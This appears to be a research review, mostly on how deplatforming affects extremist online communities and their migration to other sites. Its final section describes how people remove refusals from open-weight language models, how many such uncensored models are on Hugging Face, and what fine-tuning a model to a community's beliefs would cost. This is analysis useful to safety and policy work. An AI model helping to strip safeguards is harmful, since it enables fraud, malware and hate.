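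The anonymous forum 8chan is a useful comparison because it lost its web address twice. In January 2015, the company that had registered the address cancelled it but let the owner redirect visitors to a new one. The site regained its old ranking in less than a month. In August 2019, after three mass shooters had posted manifestos there, it lost its address again, this time without a redirect. It didn't return properly until November, under the name 8kun, and on many days afterwards it didn't rank among the top million sites.

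Squire's main example of the effect of warning is thedonald.win, whose founders had months to prepare and whose ranking held up well. Kiwi Farms also fits. When a company stopped registering the forum's address in 2021, it gave the forum 14 days to find another registrar, and Vu and colleagues saw no disruption. In 2022, companies acted much faster and the forum went down. But far more companies were involved that time, so the lack of warning may not have been the main difference.

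The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, shows that repeated bans can weaken a site. It lost its web address in August 2017 after mocking the victims of the Charlottesville rally, and companies repeatedly cancelled its new ones. The two rankings differ on the early effect. In one, the site had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level by late November, while in the other, two of its next addresses did nearly as well as the original. In both, it was struggling by 2020, after about a dozen changes of address.

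Cost mattered most for the white nationalist Nicholas Fuentes, who relied on live video. YouTube banned him in February 2020, and he moved to a smaller streaming service, DLive, where viewers gave him more than $114,000 between April 2020 and January 2021. When DLive banned him too, he had to build and pay for his own streaming site. According to the ADL, his nightly audience fell from tens of thousands on DLive to thousands on the new site.

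Four cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most. A ranking gives a site's position relative to other sites, so it is a poor measure of how many people visited. In every case the owner had decided to carry on, so a study that included owners who gave up would probably make bans look more effective.

### Why reach falls

On a large platform, many of the people who see an extremist's posts come across them because a friend shared one or the platform recommended it. A ban ends this exposure at once, but committed followers can search for where the extremist has moved. The study of 101 influencers similarly distinguishes "deliberate" from "coincidental" attention, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that bans mainly reduce the coincidental kind.

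Reddit's quarantines come close to a direct test. A quarantine adds the warning screen and hides a forum from Reddit's search and home page, but leaves its members and posts in place. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) found that the number of new users fell by 80% at the men's forum r/TheRedPill and by 58% at r/The_Donald. The warning may have put some people off, but much of the fall probably happened because fewer people came across the forums.

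A loss of newcomers shrinks a community slowly. If n people join each month and a fraction q of the members leave, membership settles at n/q. For example, a forum that gains 100 people a month and loses 5% of its members will settle at 2,000. If a ban cuts the number of newcomers by 58%, membership will eventually fall to 840, even if members leave at the same rate as before. The forum would still have nearly 1,500 members after a year, so a study lasting a few months would miss most of the decline.

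This explanation fits many of the results. The most famous influencers, who presumably had the largest casual audiences, lost the most attention. On Facebook, the least engaged followers turned away first. Parler's users had already chosen to visit a fringe network, and they could switch to Gab or Rumble in minutes. The r/The_Donald community also had a replacement ready, yet it lost most of its daily users, probably because it no longer had Reddit's passing visitors. A ready substitute seems to keep the committed audience much better than the casual one.

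Kiwi Farms and the Daily Stormer fit less well. Both were standalone sites that people mostly had to seek out, so they had less casual traffic to lose, but they still shrank a lot. Inconvenience probably explains much of this, since readers had to put up with outages and keep finding new addresses, and some evidently didn't bother. 8chan's quick recovery in 2015 supports this, because the redirect spared its readers the trouble. People who do move also tend to be less active. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* followed users from two banned subreddits to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, and found that they generally posted less there than on Reddit.

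*Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) seems to contradict the explanation, because it found that Reddit's measures against r/The_Donald affected core users more strongly than others. However, it measured only activity on Reddit. Core users were the most likely to move to thedonald.win, and much of their lost Reddit activity could have continued there.

The most engaged Facebook followers had also pulled back within two months, which is harder to explain because committed people would be expected to stay active. Thomas and Wahedi think that followers lost touch with one another once the accounts that connected them were gone. If so, banning leaders can eventually weaken a committed audience too, at least when nobody has prepared a new place for it to meet.

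People can also find a substitute on the same platform. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that after Twitter removed some accounts, related right-wing accounts produced a larger share of the tweets studied. Tweets from one group of commentators also spread 88% more than before. Twitter was introducing a new penalty system in the same period, so the removals may not have caused these changes. But someone who loses a favourite commentator may start reading another with similar views, in which case the ban would shrink that commentator's audience without shrinking the audience for their ideas.

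## Who moves to alternative platforms, and do they become more extreme?

People who follow a banned community to an alternative platform tend to have already been ruder and more emotional, with fewer other interests on the old site. It is less clear whether the move makes them more extreme. Toxicity scores rose on some alternative platforms and barely changed on others, and most studies can't separate the possible causes.

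### Which members follow a banned community

*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) compared members of r/The_Donald with members of r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people that Reddit banned in June 2015. Many r/fatpeoplehate members went to Voat, a site similar to Reddit.

The researchers treat moving as two decisions, first whether to post on the new site and then whether to keep posting on Reddit as well. They included only people who had written at least ten posts in the banned forum, and counted a member as having moved if the same username posted at least five times on the new site. By this measure, about 23% of the r/The_Donald users in the analysis moved (2,740 of 12,053), as did 11% of the r/fatpeoplehate users (916 of 8,168).

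The second decision is only visible for people who have already made the first, and they are not a random sample of the forum. The researchers therefore estimated the two together:

sᵢ = γ₀ + γxᵢ + δcᵢ

bᵢ = β₀ + βxᵢ + ψ(sᵢ)

sᵢ is member i's propensity to post on the new site, and bᵢ is whether they stay active on both. xᵢ stands for the member's traits before the ban, and cᵢ for how closely their writing matched the forum's usual language. ψ(sᵢ) corrects for the fact that only movers reach the second decision. The method assumes that writing like the rest of the forum affects whether people move, but hardly affects whether they stay on Reddit too. That is debatable, since someone who mostly speaks the forum's slang may have little reason to stay.

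| Trait before the ban | Posting on the new site | Staying on Reddit as well |
|---|---|---|
| Higher toxicity | More likely | Less likely (r/The_Donald only) |
| More emotional language | More likely | No clear link |
| Wider range of subreddits | Less likely | More likely |
| More posts in similar subreddits | More likely | No clear link |
| More contact with people already on the new site | No clear link | More likely |

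Among r/The_Donald users, those with a 20% higher toxicity score were 8% more likely to move to an alternative platform, and those with a 30% narrower range of interests were 18% more likely. Their use of angry or anxious words did not predict whether they moved.

Ties to people already on the new site predicted who would keep using both sites but, surprisingly, not who would move.

Whether users move also seems to depend on the kind of community. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compares r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret cabal of cannibals and paedophiles plotted against Donald Trump. After Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening in September 2018, an estimated 20% of its users left Reddit altogether and joined Voat, compared with 4% of r/fatpeoplehate users. About 30% of r/GreatAwakening users stayed on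 Reddit without joining Voat, compared with about 65% of r/fatpeoplehate users.

The researchers suggest that QAnon was part of its followers' identity, while mocking fat people was more of a casual pastime. This is plausible, since 70% of the r/GreatAwakening users who stayed on Reddit posted in r/The_Donald after the ban, whereas only 6% of r/fatpeoplehate users found a forum on a similar topic. But Voat had also changed between the two bans. In 2015 it was a tiny site whose servers crashed under the new arrivals, and by 2018 it already had several QAnon forums. Some of the difference in migration may be due to Voat having become a better destination.

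### Followers who were never banned

Banning one famous person can also affect the habits of people who keep their own accounts. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) used desktop browsing records from 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February 2021. Twitter banned Trump on 8 January.

On average, these people used Twitter as much right after the ban as before it, and slightly less over the following weeks. Their visits to 28 alternative sites, including Gab, Rumble and Breitbart, initially rose by about 6% and then tapered off.

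The increase in visits to alternative social networks came from readers of right-leaning news. Among people who had opened at least one page from a right-leaning outlet in early January, the share visiting each network on a given day rose by a combined total of about 9 percentage points across the networks. Among those who had opened ten or more pages, the total was 12 points. The same readers visited alternative *news* sites less often, perhaps because fewer links to them were circulating on Twitter. So these readers weren't moving to more extreme sources in general.

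Most people who took up an alternative site kept using Twitter about as much as before. Wei and Yang therefore argue that researchers should measure leaving a platform and joining another separately. They also warn that alternative sites may radicalize new visitors, but they measured only visits, over seven weeks in which the Capitol attack dominated the news. To check that Twitter's ban on Trump was responsible, they ran the same analysis on YouTube, which banned him five days later. Most of the effects disappeared, as expected if Twitter's ban had caused them, but the slight decline in use also appeared on YouTube.

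Over several years, this kind of movement can change a platform's politics even if few users change their views. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six social networks around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. Twitter lost left-leaning users and gained right-leaning ones. The users active there in both periods changed little on average, although their political leanings became more varied. Taken together, the 2024 users of Twitter and of Bluesky, a newer and strongly left-leaning network, look much like Twitter's users in 2020.

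That last comparison was made only by eye, and a person's news links show which side they are on better than how extreme they are. Still, the results suggest that self-selection can turn a mixed platform into a partisan one.

### Gab grew and became more hateful

Many researchers believe that bans make the remaining members of a group more extreme. Vu and colleagues write that deplatforming has often had this effect on hate groups, because members see it as an attack on their shared beliefs. However, several of their examples show only that groups grew or became more active, which can happen without the groups becoming more extreme. New incel forums grew quickly, for example, and banned Twitter users posted more on another network.

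Gab after the Capitol attack is a better example. Within days of 6 January 2021, the large platforms had removed Trump and begun removing tens of thousands of other accounts. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) collected 17.5 million public Gab posts for *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*. Daily posts in their sample rose from about 58,000 in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to 74,000 by April. Hate speech also rose and stayed high for months.

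Links to Parler and other signs of interest in it fell over the same period. But Amazon had taken Parler offline, so the fall is weak evidence about what its users wanted.

Buntain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Gab's existing users became more hateful or newcomers were more hateful to begin with. Newcomers alone can raise a site's rate of hateful posts. Suppose 5% of posts on a site are hateful, and newcomers then add an equal number of posts, 15% of them hateful. The site's rate doubles to 10% even though no user has become more hateful.

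### Banned users were no ruder on Gettr

Gettr, a copy of Twitter popular with the American far right, allows a fairer comparison. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, collected about 15 million posts, nearly everything posted on Gettr from its launch in July 2021 to May 2022. They compared 454 verified users that Twitter had banned, including both people and organizations, with 1,588 verified users that still had working Twitter accounts. Both groups had much the same audience on Gettr and wrote about the same subjects.

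On an average day, 53% of the users banned from Twitter used Gettr, compared with 10% of those who still had Twitter, and the banned users also stayed longer. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr and many of his supporters followed, but he quit ten days later after criticizing its policies. Many other people then left, including some who had been there since the launch, but the banned users who had joined at the launch left no faster than before.

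The obvious explanation is that they had no comparable site to move to. People who could use both sites preferred Twitter, where 69% of them were active on an average day.

Toxicity didn't follow the same pattern:

| Group | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Banned from Twitter, posting on Gettr | 0.05 |
| Still on Twitter, posting on Gettr | 0.04 |
| The same people, posting on Twitter | 0.09 |
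| Unverified Gettr users | 0.17 |

The gap between the first two rows isn't statistically significant. Toxicity also hardly changed the longer people used Gettr. People who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, which had the stricter rules. Mekacher and colleagues think this is because they could find opponents to insult there. Their tweets were more toxic when they mentioned another account, and more toxic still when it was an account they tended to quote rather than repost. Democratic politicians were typical targets.

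These results count against the idea that a ban by itself makes people more hostile, but they have limits. Verified accounts often belong to public figures and organizations, which may be careful about their language. The researchers also couldn't read the banned users' old tweets, so they don't know how those users wrote before the ban. An earlier study of Gab, however, found that users became more toxic after Twitter or Reddit banned them. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that the platform users move to may matter more than the ban.

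### The Proud Boys' followers

The people who follow a banned group may never leave the original platform. On 10 August 2018 Twitter removed 133 accounts linked to the Proud Boys, an American far-right group known for street violence. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang (2025) studied 9,728 followers who stayed on Twitter, using more than 12 million tweets from about a year either side of the ban. They fitted a forecasting model to the weekly figures from before the ban and compared its projections with the actual figures afterwards.

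A smaller share of followers' hashtagged tweets used hashtags associated with the Proud Boys. Followers linked to right-wing news sites about as often as the model predicted, and the changes in their use of hateful language and Proud Boys slogans were not statistically significant. Zhong and Zhang conclude that the group stayed largely cohesive.

This reading seems generous. After the ban, followers retweeted each other much less and outsiders more. Retweets among followers are the study's most direct sign of cohesion, and Zhong and Zhang themselves describe the fall as a loss of internal cohesion. Many of the retweets of outsiders were about Trump and conservative politics, so these people evidently kept their views, but millions of Americans shared those views without belonging to a group like the Proud Boys.

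The sample also leaves out 16,289 followers whose accounts were private or later suspended, and the suspended ones may have been among the most extreme. In the months after the ban, prosecutors charged several members over street fights and the group's founder resigned, so some changes may not be due to the ban. At most, the study shows that many ordinary followers neither gave up their politics nor became noticeably more extreme.

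### What the arrivals did to Voat

A banned community may also affect the site it moves to. Voat had general forums for jokes, games and pictures as well as extreme ones. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, tracked six of the general forums across four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020.

The researchers couldn't identify who had come from Reddit. Instead, they called anyone a newcomer whose first post in a forum came after the most recent ban. They then mapped who replied to whom each month and calculated an index of mixing:

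(E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of links between newcomers and established users, and I is the number of links within the two groups. The index is −1 if all links are within the groups and +1 if all links are between them.

Tomašević and colleagues describe two phases. From 2015 to 2018, newcomers made up most of the active users and mainly replied to one another. The index fell from −0.35 to −0.66, while the average toxicity score roughly doubled, from about 0.12 to 0.25. The matching Reddit forum for jokes stayed flat over the same years. After the QAnon ban of September 2018, the index rose to around zero and toxicity levelled off. Newcomers were now mixing with established users, but many of those users had arrived after earlier bans, and rudeness had become normal.

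In a typical month, only about 3% of newcomers had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of established users. The researchers conclude that newcomers changed the forums through their numbers, without taking over leading positions.

That conclusion needs some care. If three-quarters of a forum's users are newcomers, they make up half of its central users even when only 3.3% of them are central, compared with 10% of established users. The mixing index also depends on the size of the groups. If 80% of users are newcomers, the index is −0.36 even when everyone replies at random. Each new ban also turns all the previous newcomers into established users, which alone can make the index jump. The researchers report that the two phases still appear when they define newcomers by how long they have been on the site, so the pattern is probably not just a product of the definition.

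The cause of the doubling is less certain. Toxicity rose gradually, with no consistent jump at the bans. Regular established users fell from about 800 in 2015 to 200 by 2020, so the rise may be due as much to milder people leaving as to ruder people arriving. Voat's weak moderation could also have caused a similar rise without any bans on Reddit.

Still, the outcome seems to have depended partly on the state of the site people moved to. The r/fatpeoplehate members who arrived in 2015 spread into Voat's general forums, while most of the QAnon followers who arrived in 2018 gathered in dedicated QAnon forums. A ban that sends people to a small, unprepared site may therefore do more damage to its general forums. The difference in toxicity between Voat and Reddit also varied by subject, with Voat's technology forum on average hardly more toxic than Reddit's but its jokes forum 1.8 times as toxic.

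### Talking about moving and actually moving

Researchers often treat mentions of an alternative site, or links to it, as a sign that people are moving there. Buntain and colleagues do this for Gab and Parler, though they warn that mentioning a site isn't the same as moving to it. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (September 2026) shows how much mentions and actual moves can differ.

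The matching Voat forum had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the r/fatpeoplehate ban and 46,750 in the 90 days from the ban onwards. The share that talked about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, but the number rose from about 7 to about 260 because total activity grew so much. After the QAnon ban, activity on the matching forum rose almost tenfold, while the share that talked about moving stayed below 1% with no clear change.

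Only about 20% of the posts flagged by keyword searches were about moving to another platform, and the searches missed 87% of the posts that were. The main figures therefore come from 609 posts that one person classified by hand. The study didn't match usernames between Reddit and Voat, so it doesn't show how many of the people posting on Voat had come from Reddit.

### Effects back on Reddit

Russo and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that r/The_Donald members who joined thedonald.win but kept posting on Reddit became more toxic on Reddit as well, an effect they call spillover. In their later study, the less toxic members who moved from that forum tended to stay on both sites, so the people who brought toxicity back to Reddit may not have been the most toxic to begin with.

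*The Great Ban* (2024) tracks 13,963 users who stayed active on Reddit after their forums were banned in the mass ban of 2020. The users who left had been the most toxic, but a minority of those who stayed became much more toxic, and the researchers think this was because they resented the ban. Such increases were common among former users of r/The_Donald and rare among those of some other forums.

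Across Reddit as a whole, any such effect was probably small or brief. Buntain and colleagues found that the share of Reddit posts containing hate-speech terms rose by almost a tenth, from 6.9%, in the week of the Capitol attack, then soon returned to normal. Some of that rise will have come from people condemning hate speech, since the method counted terms regardless of the opinion expressed.

### Why the remaining group might look more extreme

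There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true of the same community:

- **Self-selection:** The more extreme members move and the milder ones don't. The average rises, but no individual changes.
- **Loss of moderating voices:** Milder members and outsiders are no longer there to object, so the people who remain gradually push each other further.
- **Grievance:** Members see the ban as an attack on their group and become more loyal to it and more hostile to others. Zhong and Zhang draw this prediction from social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their self-esteem on the groups they belong to.
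- **Looser rules:** People write what moderators used to delete. Their opinions may be the same as before.

Self-selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same people became more toxic after they moved. This was true of the matched r/The_Donald users and of the users whom the conspiracy-community study matched between Reddit and Voat. In the latter study, toxic comments rose from 28% to 36% of the total for r/GreatAwakening users, and from 25% to 35% for r/fatpeoplehate users. But following individuals doesn't distinguish between the other three causes, because a person who moves gets new rules, new company and a reason to be angry all at once.

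Comparing Voat users who left Reddit entirely with those who used both sites can help separate the effect of Voat's rules, which were the same for both groups, from the effect of losing contact with everyone on Reddit. Among r/GreatAwakening users, the toxic share rose by 10.3 percentage points for those who left Reddit and 7.5 for those who stayed on both. Among r/fatpeoplehate users, it rose less for those who left (5.2 points) than for those who stayed on both (10.5). The researchers speculate that QAnon followers had become more polarized, while r/fatpeoplehate members were enjoying the lack of rules. That explanation fits the numbers, but people chose whether to leave Reddit, so those who left may have been changing anyway.

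The Gettr study better isolates the effect of grievance because both groups were on the same site, with the same rules and audience, and only one had been through a ban. If grievance made people write more abusively, the banned group should have been ruder, but it wasn't. But the users who became much more toxic on Reddit after the 2020 ban were still under Reddit's rules, so looser rules can't explain their behaviour, though resentment or spillover from another site could.

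Timing also helps distinguish these explanations. Looser rules should have an immediate effect, grievance a quick one that perhaps fades, and the loss of moderating voices a slow one. On thedonald.win the toxic share jumped immediately, which suggests rules or grievance. On Gettr it barely rose over many months, which is evidence against a slow drift, at least among public figures. Voat's general forums did get worse slowly, but nobody tracked the same individuals there over time.

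A better test would use a site that closes by its owner's choice. Its members would lose the same contacts and might move to equally lax places, but they would have no ban to resent. Voat's closure in December 2020 might be such a case, since Vu and colleagues report that about half of its QAnon users moved to Poal, a similar site. Comparing how those users' writing changed after the move with how banned users' writing changed would help to isolate the effect of grievance over a ban.

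For now, self-selection has the strongest support, because the people who moved or left were already more toxic in several of these studies. Looser rules probably explain much of the rest on Voat and thedonald.win. The evidence is mixed for grievance and weak for a slow drift among like-minded people.

### Hostile language and violence

Even a real rise in toxicity wouldn't show that a group had become more dangerous. A forum can be full of insults even if none of its members would attack anyone, and the travel offers on thedonald.win before the Capitol attack could have been made without any offensive language.

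Russo and colleagues use a five-stage model of radicalization: reflection, exploration, connection, resolution and operation. The last two stages concern real-world action, which doesn't show up in data about posts, so the researchers studied only the first three. Their results therefore show who is drawn further into a community online, but not which of those people might become violent.

Toxicity scores can miss false claims made in polite language. Gettr's verified users had very low toxicity scores, yet false claims of election fraud circulated on the site before supporters of Brazil's defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Portuguese-language activity on Gettr increased in the weeks before the riot, but that doesn't prove the site contributed to it, since people may simply have been talking about a political crisis.

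Violence is also rare. Suppose the number of members writing abusive posts on a 100,000-person forum rises from 2,000 to 3,000. That is a large change in language, but if only five members would ever attack someone, researchers can infer almost nothing from it about whether there are now four, five or six of them. They would need records of attacks, threats or arrests. Wei and Yang cite one study of offline effects, which examined a German law requiring social networks to remove illegal posts, as evidence that moderation can reduce harm beyond the internet. However, that law applied to individual posts, not to communities that moved elsewhere.

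## How hard is it for a community to get a model that will not refuse?

A member of a fringe forum who only wants a model that seldom refuses can download one of the thousands that other people have already made, for free. Making a model that also argues for the forum's beliefs takes more work, mostly writing and checking training examples, though the computing is fairly cheap.

### The supply on Hugging Face

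10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Many models are too large to run on an ordinary computer as first released, so other users compress them and upload the smaller versions. 10a Labs counted 8,164 of these compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original.

At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request pages, so someone who wants a particular model in a form that fits their laptop can ask for it. The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other users made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while everyone else's models averaged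 about two.

Removing refusals took some knowledge of how a model works inside until late 2025, when a free program automated the job. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 55% of new originals after its release, which leaves around 150 a month made in other ways, still well above 89. Some of the growth may have come from people having more good open-weight models to alter. But 10a Labs couldn't tell how people had made about a fifth of the originals, so the program's true share may be higher.

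An AI security executive told Michigan Public that removing a model's refusals used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading lab, but that anyone with internet access and an inexpensive laptop can now do it.

The 10a Labs figures are approximate. The researchers searched mainly for telltale words, which gave them 17,727 candidates, and then had GPT-5 alone sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false matches, but no human checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The researchers also counted repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, so the same model uploaded twice could count as two. They missed private repositories and most other hosting sites, which lowers the count.

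### Why the counts differ

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counted 11,598 models.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
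| How they identified models | Links to known uncensored models and training data | Keywords and filtering rules | Keywords, then sorting by an AI model |
| Compressed copies | Included (8,647) | Included | Counted separately (8,164) |

The 10a Labs total of 12,360 includes the originals, the copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of training data. Its headline figure of 3,471 is lower than the other two mainly because it excludes all of these. Without the compressed copies, the count by Lin and colleagues falls to 2,951 models, which is fairly close to 3,471.

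That agreement is partly luck, because the two studies define uncensored models differently. Lin and colleagues looked at how models descend from one another. For example, they inferred that a model was probably uncensored if someone had trained it on data known to contain harmful material. This method finds models whose makers never used the word "uncensored", but it also counted models that had never been trained to refuse, including one general-purpose model with nearly 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj searched for words including "roleplay", which may have picked up some models that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

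In May 2026, Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that uploaders had labeled as altered in one common way, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 3,471 because uploaders can label copies as well as originals.

### Uploads and users

Most models on Hugging Face are barely used, so a large number of models doesn't imply a large number of users. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 249 of about 714,000 models on the site accounted for 80% of all downloads.

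Sokhansanj found a similar pattern among uncensored models, with five accounts responsible for 61% of the downloads. Together, the uncensored models were downloaded 43.1 million times, not much more than a single popular mainstream model (38.4 million). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of people, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new computer.

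10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the automated program appeared, while a service that lets people install models with a single command was maturing. So ease of installation seems to affect use more than the number of available models does.

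Some of these projects let people use a model without installing it. The programmers mention Telegram in 110 of them, a messaging app where a member can chat with an uncensored model as they would with any other contact.

### What removing refusals leaves unchanged

Uncensored models still refuse sometimes. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and 5 unaltered ones. The uncensored models complied with 80% on average and the unaltered ones with 19%. Uncensored models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models five times their size, so a community doesn't need expensive hardware to avoid refusals. About 3% of the uncensored models' replies were errors or nonsense, while the unaltered models produced none.

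Compliance rose least for requests involving bias, such as prejudice against a group. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they tested models on eleven kinds of harmful request:

| Type of request | Uncensored models answered | Ordinary models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% |
| Average of all eleven types | 69% | 23% |

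Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer, so the percentages are rough. Still, a typical uncensored model seems less useful to a racist forum than to a fraudster or a political campaigner. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who remove refusals don't prioritize bias. This fits how makers describe their models. Lin and colleagues counted 238 models that advertised hateful or insulting speech and 3,446 that advertised sexual or other adult role-play.

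Removing refusals doesn't change what a model learned about the shape of the Earth, so a flat-earth forum would still have to give it instructions or train it further.

None of the three counts shows how many communities have done such training. A model that argues for a flat Earth might still refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and its makers would have no particular reason to call it uncensored.

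### What it takes to teach an outlook

To teach a model its outlook, a community needs a body of text, and a long-running forum has plenty. Model makers have used such material before. Lin and colleagues found 28 sets of toxic training data that people had collected from sites such as Reddit and role-play forums, and one hobbyist trained a model on Adolf Hitler's speeches, books and letters. But forum posts are full of jokes, quarrels and half-finished thoughts, so a model trained on them alone may learn to sound like a member without learning to answer questions usefully.

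That requires example questions from users, each paired with the reply the community would want. Volunteers can write these examples, or an AI model can draft them. At least 55 of the 398 toxic datasets in the same study came from AI models. Someone still has to decide which answers are right, which may be awkward because fringe communities disagree among themselves. Flat-earthers, for example, argue about whether a dome covers the Earth.

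The computing is probably the cheapest part. Among the makers who told Lin and colleagues how they trained their models, most had adjusted only a small share of the parameters, which takes far less computing than adjusting all of them. Sokhansanj cites a team that retrained a 70-billion-parameter model to remove its safeguards for under $200. Teaching a full set of beliefs might need more examples and several attempts, but a forum would probably choose a much smaller model. A computing bill in the hundreds of dollars or less seems a reasonable guess.

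Finally, someone has to test the fine-tuned model. It may defend a flat Earth when asked directly, then contradict that in the next answer by describing the planet's orbit correctly. Fine-tuning may also make it worse at unrelated tasks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that volunteers write 2,000 example answers at five minutes each, which takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Checking 300 replies from each version at two minutes each would add ten hours per round of testing. At $20 an hour, the labour for the first version would be worth about $3,500, many times the likely computing bill. Drafting the answers with AI would save much of this time, though somebody who knows the community's beliefs would still need to read them.

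A forum can avoid nearly all of this work by writing a page of instructions for a model that someone else has already uncensored. Some makers of hacking tools do this. 10a Labs found that their products were ordinary applications running on uncensored models, and that the makers supplied the criminal purpose through instructions and design, without changing the models further. A fringe community could do the same, so the main obstacle to fine-tuning may be finding someone who thinks it is worth the effort.

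### How good the model would be

Open-weight models are now a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was 93 days behind and Amazon's newest was 177.

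These figures describe the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Uncensored models are usually much smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up around 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range graphics card, and compressed versions can run on some phones.

For better home equipment, Epoch AI estimates that a single top-of-the-range gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests. Further training by amateurs could also widen it. A community's model might therefore be a year or more behind on home equipment, and further behind on a cheap laptop.

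Open models lag behind closed ones, but the gap hardly matters for most of what a non-violent fringe community wants. The leading assistants of late 2025 could already write a fluent flat-earth essay when they did not refuse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete, and judges that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, a limit well above the time it takes to write a forum post.

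The gap between open models and the best closed ones matters more for dangerous technical work. Security researchers told Michigan Public that companies using the best closed models to find and fix software flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. The gap may also make it harder for a community to keep members, since someone who uses a leading assistant at work will notice if the forum's chatbot is slow and loses track of conversations.

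### What hosts forbid

Hugging Face is the obvious place to restrict the supply of models that will not refuse. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, users must also take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts. These rules don't prohibit a flat-earth chatbot, though they might prohibit one made for a violent movement.

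Enforcement depends largely on user reports. A user who reports a repository has to give a reason, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report then opens a public discussion. This is transparent, but it may deter people who don't want to argue publicly with an extremist group. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified were labeled as not suitable for all audiences.

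It is hard to tell which models Hugging Face will remove. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the company took down one that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same maker, as well as models that other people advertised for offensive hacking. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently.

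Hugging Face's rule is hard to apply consistently because a model without safeguards can help a novelist or a security researcher as well as someone planning a cyberattack, and its maker may have had no particular use in mind. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make safeguards easier to remove, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". If Hugging Face struggles to apply its rule to models that their makers advertise for hacking, it will probably struggle more with a model that only produces unpopular opinions.

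The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the site would remain an open platform and support open-weight models from every builder. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make the site's rules on altered models stricter or looser.

### What happens after a takedown

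If a host deletes an original model, the copies remain. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites for the uncensored models they had found, and 33% were already on at least one. Some of these sites copy models from Hugging Face to make their own collections more attractive, so the models spread even when their makers do nothing.

10a Labs suggests that acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies would have more effect than acting against the many that make originals. One of the three largest copying accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. According to 10a Labs, other copies of those models are still available elsewhere. Other users could also repackage any originals that are still up, so losing a big account may inconvenience a community without stopping it for long.

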